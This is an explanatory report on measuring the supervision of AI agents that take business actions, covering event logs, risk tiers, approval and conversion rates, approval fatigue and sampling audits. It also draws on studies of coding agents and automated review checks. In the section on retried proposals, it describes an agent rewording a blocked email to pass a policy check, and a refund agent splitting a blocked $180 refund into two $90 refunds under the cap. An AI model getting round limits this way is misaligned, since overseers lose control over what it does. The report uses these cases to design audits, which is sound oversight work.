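# Measuring the supervision of AI agents that propose and carry out business actions

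## What is there to measure when an AI agent proposes business actions?

An AI agent is an AI system that can act through tools. With the right access, it can issue a refund, pay a supplier, change a customer's record or deploy new software, whereas a chatbot produces text for someone to read. According to Fintech News Singapore, agents in finance may initiate payments, submit trading orders, approve credit applications and settle insurance claims. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bank DBS already has agents that draft credit assessments for about 1,500 employees, and that each week the payments company Stripe merges more than 1,300 code changes written by agents and reviewed by people.

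A company that connects an agent to its payment system rarely wants every action to run unchecked, and rarely has the staff to check each one. Commonly, some actions run without prior human approval, some wait for a person to approve them, and an automatic rule blocks the rest. Regulators have begun to describe similar arrangements. The SAFR framework, which the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed in July 2026, covers how firms assess an agent's actions before execution and which records they keep, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026).

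Supervising an AI agent produces counts and times, such as the number of actions that ran, the hours that requests waited and the number of payments that went wrong. Managers use these figures to judge whether the controls stop harmful actions and how much delay and annoyance the controls cause. Each figure depends on a record of what happened to individual proposals.

### One payment from start to finish

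Suppose a wholesaler's accounts department uses an agent to handle supplier invoices, and the agent proposes to pay $4,180 to a packaging supplier. A proposal is one specific action that an agent asks to take, including its target (here, the supplier's bank account) and its values (the amount, currency and date).

Software then compares the proposal with the company's rules. It checks that the supplier is on file, that the account number matches, and that the company hasn't already paid the invoice. If the proposal failed any of these checks, the software would stop it, and it would be a blocked attempt. This proposal passes, but another rule holds every payment above $1,000 until a person has decided on it. The proposal therefore becomes an approval request and joins the queue of a reviewer, the person who decides on such requests. A $300 bill would have gone through as an automatic action,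 meaning one that runs without a person deciding on it first.

The reviewer opens the request at 9:40, notices that the agent has overlooked a credit note worth 5% of the invoice, lowers the amount to $3,971 and accepts the payment at 9:43. The payment is now an approved action, which means any action that runs after a reviewer has accepted it, changed or unchanged. The reviewer could also have rejected the request or left it unanswered until it expired.

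To make the payment, the software still has to send the instruction to the bank, which returns either a reference number or an error. The next morning, a colleague or a second program verifies the result by comparing what the reviewer approved, what the bank carried out, what changed in the ledger and what the agent reported. If the account on file was out of date and the money went to a stranger, the company has to ask for it back, which is a new action with its own delays. The record then needs both the time the error was discovered and the time the company got the money back.

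The payment has passed through most of the states a proposal can be in. Each state needs at least one timestamp and a few fields.

| State | What has happened | Time to log | Fields to log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The agent has submitted an action | Submission | Task and proposal identifiers, agent and model version, risk tier, target, values proposed |
| Blocked | A rule or automatic check has stopped it | Check | Rule applied and its version, reason |
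| Cleared to run automatically | The rules let it run with no person deciding | Check | Rule applied and its version |
| Waiting for approval | A rule has held it for a reviewer | Creation of the request, first opening | Rule applied, what the reviewer saw |
| Approved | A reviewer has accepted it, changed or unchanged | Decision | Reviewer, values approved |
| Rejected | A reviewer has turned it down | Decision | Reviewer, reason |
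| Expired | The time limit has passed with no decision | Expiry | What the software did next |
| Launched | The software has sent the instruction | Sending | Exact instruction and values |
| Executed or failed | The target system has replied | Reply | Result, reference number or error |
| Verified | Someone has compared the records | Comparison | Records compared, any mismatch |
| Reversed | Someone has restored the correct state | Discovery, restoration | Who acted, and how |

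### The event log

Most systems record less than this for an invoice. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that current traces, the step-by-step records of an agent's run, rarely mark retries and approvals as separate phases. It also distinguishes between whether an action appears in the record and whether enough of its fields survive for anyone to reconstruct it. For example, a log may have an entry for every database query but omit which data the agent requested.

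A single missing field can make it impossible to check whether a rule was followed. Suppose the wholesaler forbids anyone to approve a payment they requested themselves, but the log has no field for the requester. Nian and colleagues show that such a rule is undecidable from the record, meaning that an auditor can establish neither compliance nor violation. More log entries of the same kind would not help. This is a practical reason to list the rules first and derive the log's fields from them.

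*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) gives a detailed schema for such a log. Each event has eight parts: the action the model proposed, the rules that applied and their verdicts, the human approval, the command that actually ran, its effects, the information the agent had drawn on, the software versions, and any delegation from another agent. The approval part includes the approver's identity, the time and the prompt the approver saw. The schema deliberately leaves out the model's reasoning, because reasoning varies between model providers and raises privacy concerns. On synthetic workloads, searches over these structured fields for rule checks returned only correct results, while only about one in 77 results from a plain text search was correct (a precision of 0.013). Storage is not a good reason to keep a less detailed log, since the full system added about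 512 bytes per event. At ten events per proposal, 10,000 proposals would take up about 51 megabytes.

Version fields are needed when part of an agent changes in the middle of a month. Hsu and colleagues treat a deployed agent as a particular combination of model and version, surrounding software, tools, credentials, operating environment and owner at a particular time. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) likewise recommends that auditors see the versions of the policy, the model and the harness, which is the software that runs the model as an agent. If the wholesaler switches to a new model on the 14th, its averages for that month combine the results of two agents, and only the version field makes it possible to separate them.

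Refusals need entries too. In the design of *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026), every decision on a proposal produces exactly one entry in a log that nobody can delete from, and the entry for a refusal includes the reason. Expiry is harder to record because nothing happens. Nian and colleagues note that a gap in a record can mean that a phase did not occur or that nobody recorded it, and they treat the ambiguity as unsolved. For approval requests, an easy remedy is to have the software write an entry when the time limit passes.

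None of this makes a log complete. Bindschaedler and colleagues guarantee that nobody can alter recorded events unnoticed, but they say they do not guarantee that every event reaches the recorder. For measurement, completeness matters at least as much as tamper detection, because a missing proposal shrinks the total used to calculate every percentage. A company can test for gaps by checking its bank statement for payments that have no proposal in the log.

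### How existing tools record decisions

LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, part of the documentation for a framework for building agents, lists four ways a reviewer can answer a held tool call: approve, edit, reject and respond. Approve corresponds to approval without a change, and edit to approval with one. When a reviewer edits a call, the software sends the agent a notice that the call that ran differs from the one in the agent's message, so the log needs both the proposed and the approved values.

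Unlike the other answers, respond is for tools that only ask a person a question, and the software passes the person's reply to the agent as a successful result. LangChain warns against using it to deny an action. If a reviewer does so anyway, the log records a success even though the action was not carried out. There is also no answer for expiry. A call that nobody answers stays pending, so a company that wants a time limit has to build one.

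LangChain's handling of approvals is also a good reason to log decisions and executions separately. A developer can write a condition that sends only some tool calls to a person for review, and the software evaluates that condition again when the agent resumes. If the condition no longer requires review, the software ignores the reviewer's answer and runs the tool, even if the reviewer rejected the call. Counting every rejection as a prevented action could therefore include actions that were carried out.

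Coding agents have the most developed records. Anthropic's *Monitoring usage* describes the telemetry, or usage records, of its coding agent Claude Code. Each permission decision produces a `tool_decision` event with a time, an identifier for the tool call, the value "accept" or "reject", and the source of the decision. The source can be a setting, a script written by the company using Claude Code, or one of four kinds of user choice. Anthropic uses the same event in its Cowork product. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability*, describes a similar event in OpenAI's Codex. A company can use these events to list every shell command that a person approved in the past day.

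These events are rich, and easy to miscount:

- When a user picks the option to stop asking about a kind of call, interactive sessions log that choice as the user's and every later matching call as "config", meaning a setting decided it. In non-interactive sessions the later calls carry the user's label too, so a single click can look like hundreds of human approvals.
- "Config" also covers company policy, tools that are safe by nature and even some failures of the permission prompt. The event does not distinguish them.
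- If the user dismisses the prompt without answering, the event carries the value "reject". That is closer to an expired request than to a refusal, and only the source field keeps the two apart.
- A rejected call produces no result event. A dashboard that someone builds from results alone will therefore have an acceptance rate of 100%.

By default, the events also leave out most of a call's details, so the log may show that a shell command was rejected but not what the command was. A separate, optional record measures the length of the wait for permission.

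When volume is high, people are tempted to keep only a sample. Vaughan suggests sampling at 10% for routine monitoring, which is sensible for tracking speed and cost but unreliable for counting rare events. If 20 high-risk payments were blocked in a month, a 10% sample would include about two of them.

### Risk tiers

A risk tier is a set of actions that a company groups by how much harm they could do and how hard they are to undo. Tiers determine which proposals go to a person, and they keep a thousand address corrections from obscuring one large transfer in the statistics. *OpenAI Agent Design Patterns*, a summary of OpenAI's guidance, describes rating each tool as low, medium or high risk based on reversibility, level of access and financial impact, and pausing before actions such as a large refund.

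Hsu and colleagues give reversibility the most careful treatment, sorting actions into twelve classes. Drafting a memo is fully reversible, writing an internal case note is reversible, messaging a customer is hard to reverse, and moving funds is irreversible. Changing access rights is worse still, because it can expand what the agent can do next. On this scale alone, an unsupervised agent that only reads data is a lower risk than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. Separate labels record how sensitive the data is and how many parties the system affects.

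HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight*, the manual for a platform whose agents can run factory equipment, divides reversibility into two questions. The first is whether you can restore the previous state and how long that takes. The second is whether anything outside the platform acts on the result before you can undo it. An email to a customer fails the second test immediately. The manual also notes that changing a threshold on one sensor and changing it across a whole site fall in the same tier, although their consequences differ, and advises planning for the widest effect an action can have.

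These criteria can conflict. Every payment ranks near the top by reversibility, including a $12 refund that ranks at the bottom by value. If a company sent every such refund to a reviewer, its reviewers would soon approve them without looking. Most companies will rank small sums by value, which is defensible as long as they also watch the total. The tier should therefore depend on the proposal and its amount, since the same refund tool can pay out $12 or $12,000. LangChain's conditions allow this because they can inspect the values of each call.

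The tier alone does not determine what happens when no reviewer answers. By default, HiveMQ waits five minutes and then proceeds as if a person had approved. The manual recommends rejection for high-impact actions, but a company has to set this itself. An expired request may therefore have been executed, so the log should have a field that records whether it was.

### An invented month

Suppose the wholesaler's finance agent makes 10,000 proposals in a month. All the figures are invented. The low tier covers corrections to internal records and refunds up to $100. The medium tier covers larger refunds and payments of up to $5,000 to suppliers on file. The high tier covers larger payments and any change to a supplier's bank details. At this company, an expired request does not run.

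| | Low | Medium | High | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Proposals | 8,000 | 1,700 | 300 | 10,000 |
| Cleared to run automatically | 7,600 | 500 | 0 | 8,100 |
| Approval requests | 360 | 1,140 | 280 | 1,780 |
| Blocked | 40 | 60 | 20 | 120 |
| *Requests: approved unchanged* | 338 | 1,000 | 210 | 1,548 |
| *Requests: approved with a change* | 7 | 60 | 28 | 95 |
| *Requests: rejected* | 5 | 30 | 14 | 49 |
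| *Requests: expired* | 10 | 50 | 28 | 88 |
| Actions launched | 7,945 | 1,560 | 238 | 9,743 |
| Failed with an error | 35 | 6 | 2 | 43 |
| Actions executed | 7,910 | 1,554 | 236 | 9,700 |

The launched actions are the 8,100 automatic ones plus the 1,643 that reviewers approved. Of the 300 proposals that never took effect, 120 were blocked, 49 were rejected, 88 expired and 43 failed.

### Every rate needs a denominator

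The wholesaler's reviewers rejected 49 requests, which is 0.5% of all proposals, 2.8% of the 1,780 approval requests, and 2.9% of the 1,692 requests that received a decision. In the high tier, they rejected 14 of 280 requests, or 5%. All four percentages are correct, so a manager can make the controls look light or strict by choosing which one to report.

Averages across tiers can also mislead, because they change with the mix of proposals. Rules blocked 0.5% of low-tier proposals, 3.5% of medium-tier proposals and 6.7% of high-tier proposals, or 1.2% overall. If only the number of low-tier proposals doubled next month and each tier's rate stayed the same, the overall rate would fall to 0.9%, which could be mistaken for better behaviour by the agent.

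*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) has a rule that applies well here. Before anyone checks a claim about an agent, the claim must specify its policy, its scope, the records that would settle it and who writes those records. "Reviewers reject 3% of requests" specifies none of these. A complete version would be "In June, under version 12 of the payment rules, reviewers rejected 49 of the 1,692 requests they decided, according to the approval system's log". Specifying who writes the records matters because the agent being supervised often records its own approvals.

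### Five tries at one refund

The hardest denominator to define is the number of proposals. Suppose the wholesaler caps refunds for late delivery at $100. The agent proposes a refund of $180, and a rule blocks it. The agent then submits the same refund four more times. These attempts could be counted as one proposal or five.

Five submissions for the same piece of work are five proposals within one task, and the log should allow both counts. Each submission received a new decision, so each has its own proposal identifier and log entry. All five share a task identifier, which stands for the work the agent is trying to finish. Counting by proposal gives the load on the controls, and counting by task gives the number of customers or invoices behind it. The two counts can differ widely. The 20 blocked proposals in the high tier might be 20 unrelated payments or four payments that the agent tried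 five times each, and the two cases would call for quite different responses. The 10,000 in the table is the number of submissions.

A technical retry belongs to the original proposal. If the connection to the bank drops after approval and the software sends the instruction again, nobody has a new decision to make. Some software can still ask for a second approval. In one of LangChain's modes, retried calls go back to the reviewer as new requests if a developer puts the retry and approval components in the wrong order. The opposite error is to carry out the same proposal twice, which can result in a duplicate payment. When someone submits several answers together and one is invalid, the tools for the others can run while their requests still appear to be pending, and answering those requests again runs the tools twice. If the payment instruction includes the proposal identifier, the payment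 system can recognise the duplicate.

For business actions, a refund case or invoice number is a better task identifier than a prompt identifier because it stays the same across sessions and agents. Claude Code attaches a prompt identifier to every event that follows from one user request, which lets a reader group the tool calls for that request. But the identifier changes with the next prompt, so a user who types "try again" starts a new group.

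The link matters most when the agent changes something between tries. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. An auditor who sees only the final email cannot tell whether the agent complied with the policy from the start or found a way around it. Similarly, after its fifth block, the refund agent could propose two separate refunds of $90, and both would run automatically because each is under the $100 cap. Someone reading the log one proposal at a time would see five blocked attempts and two ordinary refunds. They would have to group the proposals by task to see that the customer received $180, which is over the limit.

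## How many proposals become actions, and how many without approval?

The conversion rate is the share of proposals that end as executed actions. In the wholesaler's invented month, 9,700 of the 10,000 proposals were executed, a conversion rate of 97.0%. The rate was 98.9% in the low tier (7,910 of 8,000), 91.4% in the medium tier (1,554 of 1,700) and 78.7% in the high tier (236 of 300). High-tier proposals barely affect the overall rate because they make up only 3% of the total. If none of them had been executed, the overall rate would still have been 94.6%, and a manager who watched only that number could have missed that large payments had stopped completely.

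The automatic share is the number of automatic actions divided by all actions launched. The wholesaler's was 83.1% (8,100 of 9,743). It was 95.7% in the low tier, 32.1% in the medium tier and zero in the high tier. Conversion and the automatic share can rise or fall together for reasons unrelated to the agent. If the wholesaler let more payments run without approval, fewer requests would expire and conversion would rise, even if the proposals were no better.

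The count depends on whether approval by software counts as approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Of these, 9,280 ran inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a command can reach. The other 720 went to a second AI agent, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. If a person had reviewed all 720, about 93% of the actions would have run without a human decision. With the second agent reviewing them, the share is close to 100%, because no person decided on the 713 it approved. A log therefore needs different labels for approval by a person and approval by software.

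Human approval can also be a formality, and Hsu and colleagues point out that the agent then has more autonomy in practice than the policy states. The share of actions logged as automatic is therefore best read as a minimum for the share that went ahead without real review.

### Why conversion is low

Of the 300 high-tier proposals, 64 never took effect: rules blocked 20, reviewers rejected 14, 28 expired and 2 failed with an error. Poor proposals, overcautious rules and slow reviewers can all lower conversion, and each needs a different remedy. Expiry caused the largest loss here. If reviewers had approved all 28 expired requests and the payments had gone through, conversion would have been 88.0%, so the wholesaler should examine the review queue before looking for faults in the agent.

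The counts narrow down the possible causes of a drop, but they can't show whether a blocked payment was wrong or the rule was too strict. Someone who knows the work has to take a sample of blocked and rejected proposals and judge each one from the invoice and the contract. If most of the blocked ones were sound, the rule needs changing. If a request expired and a colleague later made the same payment by hand, the proposal was probably sound and the reviewer slow. A drop that starts with a new version of the rules probably has a different cause from one that starts with a new model.

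Researchers have done this kind of sorting for pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a software project, which a maintainer can merge into the project or close. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, examined 600 rejected pull requests from five coding agents:

| Cause of rejection | Share |
|---|---:|
| No meaningful human involvement before closure | 38% |
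| Unsuitable for the project, mostly duplicates of other work | 31% |
| Faults in the code, mostly failed automated tests | 22% |
| Agent ignored instructions or raised licence concerns | 2% |
| No longer accessible | 6% |

Fewer than a quarter of the rejections came from faults someone found in the code, though the abandoned requests may have had faults too. The sample was balanced across the five agents, so the shares aren't representative of rejections in general. When a maintainer closes a duplicate, one proposal fails but the work may still get done, so the share of tasks completed can be higher than the share of proposals accepted.

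This sorting is much easier when reviewers record their reasons. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents' attempts to make software faster, found no stated reason for 61% of rejections. Requiring reviewers to pick a reason from a short list would spare the wholesaler most of the guesswork.

Overcautious rules can greatly increase the share of actions blocked. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that some business customers of the code editor Cursor used to have roughly 40% of agent actions blocked. Cursor's newer automatic check, which considers the context of an action, blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. The two percentages have different denominators, because the newer check reviews only actions that simpler rules haven't already cleared. Still, a 40% block rate in ordinary programming is more likely due to overly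 broad rules than to an agent that is wrong 40% of the time.

### Acceptance rates for pull requests written by agents

Pull requests are also the best public source of conversion rates, because the code-hosting site GitHub shows both the proposal and its outcome. *AIDev* (2026) is a dataset of 932,791 pull requests that five agents opened in 116,211 projects up to August 2025. Most studies use its 33,596 pull requests to projects with more than 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. Ehsani and colleagues report that maintainers merged 71.5% of these. The table combines their totals for each agent with the rates by task in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026).

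| Agent | Pull requests | All tasks | Documentation | New features | Bug fixes | Performance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 82.6% | 92% | 81% | 82% | 68% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65.2% | 74% | 60% | 68% | 46% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59.0% | 75% | 57% | 57% | 67% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 53.8% | 71% | 54% | 43% | 35% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43.0% | 61% | 38% | 42% | 27% |

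Every agent's documentation changes are accepted more often than its performance changes, much as the wholesaler's address corrections are accepted more often than its large payments. Some of the rates are based on very few pull requests, however, and Claude Code's 67% for performance comes from only three. Rahman and colleagues give Claude Code an overall average of 66% rather than 59% because they weight every type of task equally, so those three pull requests count as much as the 250 for new features.

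The table covers agents from 2025, so it doesn't show which agent is best now. It wasn't a reliable ranking in 2025 either. Logicstar's *Agents in the Wild*, a running count of pull requests on GitHub, warns that Codex opens a pull request only after a person has approved it, while Copilot opens drafts without prior approval. Many poor proposals from Codex would therefore never have been counted.

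Copilot's acceptance rate also depends heavily on which pull requests are in the denominator. The table's 43% counts requests that were still open as not merged. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) found 69% among 7,581 closed pull requests from a later period, all started by a developer assigning Copilot a task. Logicstar's figure is 77% of closed requests, which would be 62% with open ones included. For Devin, *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports 61.6% instead of 53.8% after keeping only closed requests with a review or comment from someone other than the creator. A company can avoid part of this problem by grouping proposals by the month they were created and waiting to calculate the rate until each has been executed, blocked or rejected, or has expired or failed.

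Merge rates also depend on the mix of projects each agent works on. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) counted 9,428 agent pull requests in popular Python projects. Maintainers merged 90% of those from Codex and 76% of those from Claude Code. After a statistical adjustment for differences between projects, the rates were 74% for Codex and 84% for Claude Code, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The rate for pull requests by people was about 85%. The wholesaler would have the same problem comparing its agents if it gave one the easy invoices and another the disputed ones.

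A merge doesn't always mean someone reviewed the change. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, found that 57.7% of merged agent pull requests in the popular projects were merged within six minutes of being opened. Many of these merges may be closer to automatic actions than to approved ones, although a developer could have read the code before the pull request was opened. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of agent pull requests with no review fell from over 50% to roughly 12% by February 2026, slightly below the share of about 14% for human pull requests.

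Acceptance also doesn't show that a proposal was sound. Qi and colleagues re-ran 30 merged performance fixes, and only 18 delivered the claimed improvement. Three delivered less than claimed, and nine produced no significant gain or made things worse. Of 23 rejected fixes, six delivered the claimed improvement. Acceptance depended more on the agent's track record in a project, rising from 31–37% to 70% as that record grew. A rising conversion rate could similarly mean that the wholesaler's reviewers have become used to the agent.

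### How often agents act without a person

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a wider range of work. Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies' software uses to reach its models, and had its model Claude classify each call using the instructions and conversation around it. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

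The 73% measures human involvement rather than approval, since a person can be involved in a conversation without deciding on a particular action. When Anthropic's staff checked the classifications, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement when there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. However, it can't see any review that takes place later in a customer's own systems, and counting such reviews would raise the figure. Estimated involvement was 67% of calls on highly complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest.

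The 0.8% amounts to about 8,000 calls in the sample, but it isn't a useful benchmark for an agent whose job is to pay suppliers. The percentage depends on whether you count calls or tasks. If an agent edits a file 99 times and then sends one email in each task, only 1% of its calls are irreversible, but every task includes an irreversible action. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, and finance accounted for no more than a few percent. Anthropic also couldn't tell real actions from tests, so some of the financial trades may have been simulated.

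### Interruptions

Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own product. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users who had reached 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.

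Anthropic infers that experienced users replace step-by-step approval with monitoring, and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but there are other explanations. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some of the rise in auto-approval may just be people changing a setting. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. The data also covers only people who signed up after mid-September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study was a very heavy user and may have worked differently from the start.

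A company that stops requiring approval for a group of actions has to start counting interruptions. Suppose the wholesaler lets all refunds up to $500 run automatically. Its log will no longer contain rejections or edits of those refunds, because nobody is asked to approve them. A clerk who spots a mistake can only stop the agent partway through its work or reverse the refund afterwards. Without a record of interruptions, the company can't tell from the log whether the clerk is watching the agent closely or not at all.

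The interruption rate is the number of turns or tasks that a person stops, divided by the number that ran. The record of each interruption should include who stopped the agent, when, why, and how many actions had already taken effect. Stopping a batch of 40 refunds after the second prevents 38 of them, while stopping it after the 39th prevents only one. A single bank transfer may be over before anyone can react, so a company that relies on interruptions needs to build in a delay, for example by holding automatic payments for half an hour.

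A high interruption rate can result from more mistakes by the agent or closer attention from people. The reasons for interruptions help to separate the two. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some people interrupted because they already had what they needed. Sohail and colleagues offer some evidence that intervention can be a good sign. Maintainers merged 78% of the Copilot pull requests in which a developer had sent the agent back with comments, compared with 62% of the rest. However, developers may comment mostly on work they already want to keep.

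The unit of measurement matters here as well. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025. Experienced users, however, intervened more often per turn than new ones. These findings don't conflict, because they cover different groups and use different units, but putting them on the same chart could mislead a manager.

### Harm by route

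Companies most want to know whether automatic actions do more damage than approved ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) contains a rare comparison of the two from real use. In auto mode, an automatic check reviews tool calls and blocks those it considers dangerous, and the user sees far fewer approval prompts. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage on the level of deleting rows from a live database.

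At severity 7 or above, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. There was a gap at every severity level Anthropic tested.

This is evidence against the assumption that a human click makes an action safer, but the comparison has serious weaknesses. It covers only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report what share of each kind it flagged. Suppose there were 100,000 manual sessions and 100,000 in auto mode, and the pipeline flagged 1,000 of the manual sessions and 3,000 of those in auto mode. At the rates above, 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would be harmful, so auto mode would be slightly worse. Also, if the grading model misses the same kinds of harm as the automatic check, it will overlook the harm that the check let through.

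Users also chose their own mode. People working on live systems may have kept manual approval because their work was riskier, and their sessions would then contain more serious harm in either mode. A controlled study of 1,053 testers, reported in the same post, avoids this problem and also favours auto mode. But the result concerns one check on coding work, and Anthropic published it to support a change to its own product. It doesn't show that the wholesaler could remove approvals and rely on a $100 cap.

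The wholesaler could make a better comparison with its own data. It could choose a type of refund where either approval or automatic execution is acceptable, assign cases to one or the other at random, and have someone who doesn't know which route each case took check the outcomes. It would need to count errors per refund executed, including refunds that nobody had flagged.

### Auditing automatic actions with a sample

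Nobody looked at the 8,100 automatic actions before they ran, so the only way to learn their error rate is to check some afterwards. If an accountant draws 400 at random, compares each with the invoice or the customer's complaint, and finds no errors, some of the other 7,700 could still be wrong.

If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that 400 random actions contain no errors is (1 − *p*)^400. The highest error rate reasonably compatible with the result is the one at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^400 = 0.05 gives a *p* of about 0.75%. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper limit at 95% confidence at about 3/*n* after *n* checks with no errors, and 3/400 is also 0.75%. The clean sample is thus compatible with about 61 wrong actions among the month's 8,100. One error among the 400 would raise the limit to about 1.2%, or 96 actions.

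Tighter limits are expensive. To get down to 0.1%, the accountant would have to check 3,000 actions and find nothing wrong.

The accountant should also sample each tier separately. A simple random sample of 400 would include only about 25 of the 500 medium-tier actions, and even if none of those 25 had errors, the tier's error rate could still be as high as about 12%, or 60 actions. If the accountant instead took 200 from each tier and found no errors, the upper limit would be 1.5% in both, or about 8 actions in the medium tier and 114 in the low tier, where each mistake does less harm.

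The calculation assumes that the accountant recognises every error. If she would notice only 80% of them, the 400 checks count as only 320, and the limit rises to about 0.94%, or 76 actions. The calculation also assumes that the checked actions were drawn at random. Checking the largest or strangest-looking refunds is a good way to find errors, but the company should leave those results out of the estimate. Some errors, like the $180 refund split in two, can't be seen in any single action, so for part of the audit the company should draw whole tasks at random and check everything the agent did in each.

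## Does a high approval rate mean that proposals are being checked?

The approval rate is the share of decided requests that reviewers accept, with or without a change. In the wholesaler's invented month, reviewers decided 1,692 requests and accepted 1,643 of them, a rate of 97.1%. The rate was 98.6% in the low tier, 97.2% in the medium tier and 94.4% in the high tier. The 88 expired requests don't count, because nobody decided on them.

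A rate this high could mean that careful reviewers found little to reject, or that reviewers approved nearly everything without opening the invoices. A little algebra shows why the approval rate is the same in both cases.

### One equation with three unknowns

Let *b* be the share of decided requests that are wrong, in the sense that a reviewer ought to reject them. Let *h* be the catch rate, the share of wrong proposals that reviewers reject, and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of sound proposals that they reject. Every rejected proposal is either wrong or sound, so:

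rejection rate = *b*·*h* + (1 − *b*)·*f*

The wholesaler knows only the left-hand side, which is 49 out of 1,692, or 2.9%. Very different combinations on the right produce that figure:

| Wrong proposals (*b*) | Catch rate (*h*) | False alarm rate (*f*) | Wrong and rejected | Wrong and approved | Sound but rejected |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3% | 97% | 0% | 49 | 2 | 0 |
| 1% | 90% | 2% | 15 | 2 | 34 |
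| 10% | 29% | 0% | 49 | 120 | 0 |
| 10% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 5 | 164 | 44 |

The approval rate is 97.1% in every row, even though the reviewers in the first row are excellent. In the last row, they reject about one request in 35 at random, without reading any, and let through 164 wrong payments and refunds.

The approval rate does put an upper limit on how many wrong proposals the reviewers caught. They rejected 49, so they caught at most 49. If the wholesaler had independent evidence that 10% of the requests were wrong, it would know that reviewers caught at most 29% of the wrong ones.

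A change in the approval rate is just as ambiguous. If the rate rises to 98.5% next month, the agent may be making fewer mistakes, the reviewers may be missing more of them, or the reviewers may have stopped raising needless objections. The equation also counts a request that a reviewer corrected and then approved as an ordinary approval, although the correction may have prevented a loss.

### Approval fatigue

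Users of coding agents approve about as often as the wholesaler's reviewers do. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks for permission before it runs most commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that users accept 93% of these prompts, and in August Anthropic gave a figure of 97%. The two figures may cover different users, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that people became less careful. Later figures will be even harder to compare. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions, so the remaining prompts will go mostly to people who chose to keep them.

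Anthropic attributes the high rate to approval fatigue, meaning that people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. It points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a whole task, but only 3% of individual permission prompts. Users are clearly willing to refuse, but a plan has many parts to disagree with, and a user may reject one just to refine it, whereas most single commands are harmless. In the equation, *b* is probably much larger for plans, so people would reject more plans than prompts even if they checked both equally carefully.

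Users' own accounts are more direct evidence. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, found that participants' repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

Some approval prompts also give reviewers too little information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports, and human review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to run everything without asking, in some cases because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompts showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets any code inside that script run. Even a rested, attentive reviewer would miss the danger, so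 a company with a low catch rate should examine its approval screen before blaming its reviewers.

### The study with 1,053 testers

Measuring a catch rate directly requires knowing which proposals are wrong, so Anthropic created the wrong proposals itself. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

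The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. The automatic check in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check caught 800 commands that the testers missed, and the testers caught 6 that the check missed. The rest of the table follows from these numbers.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
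| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check stopped alone. The testers caught just 5% of the commands that the check allowed, where a backup was most needed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

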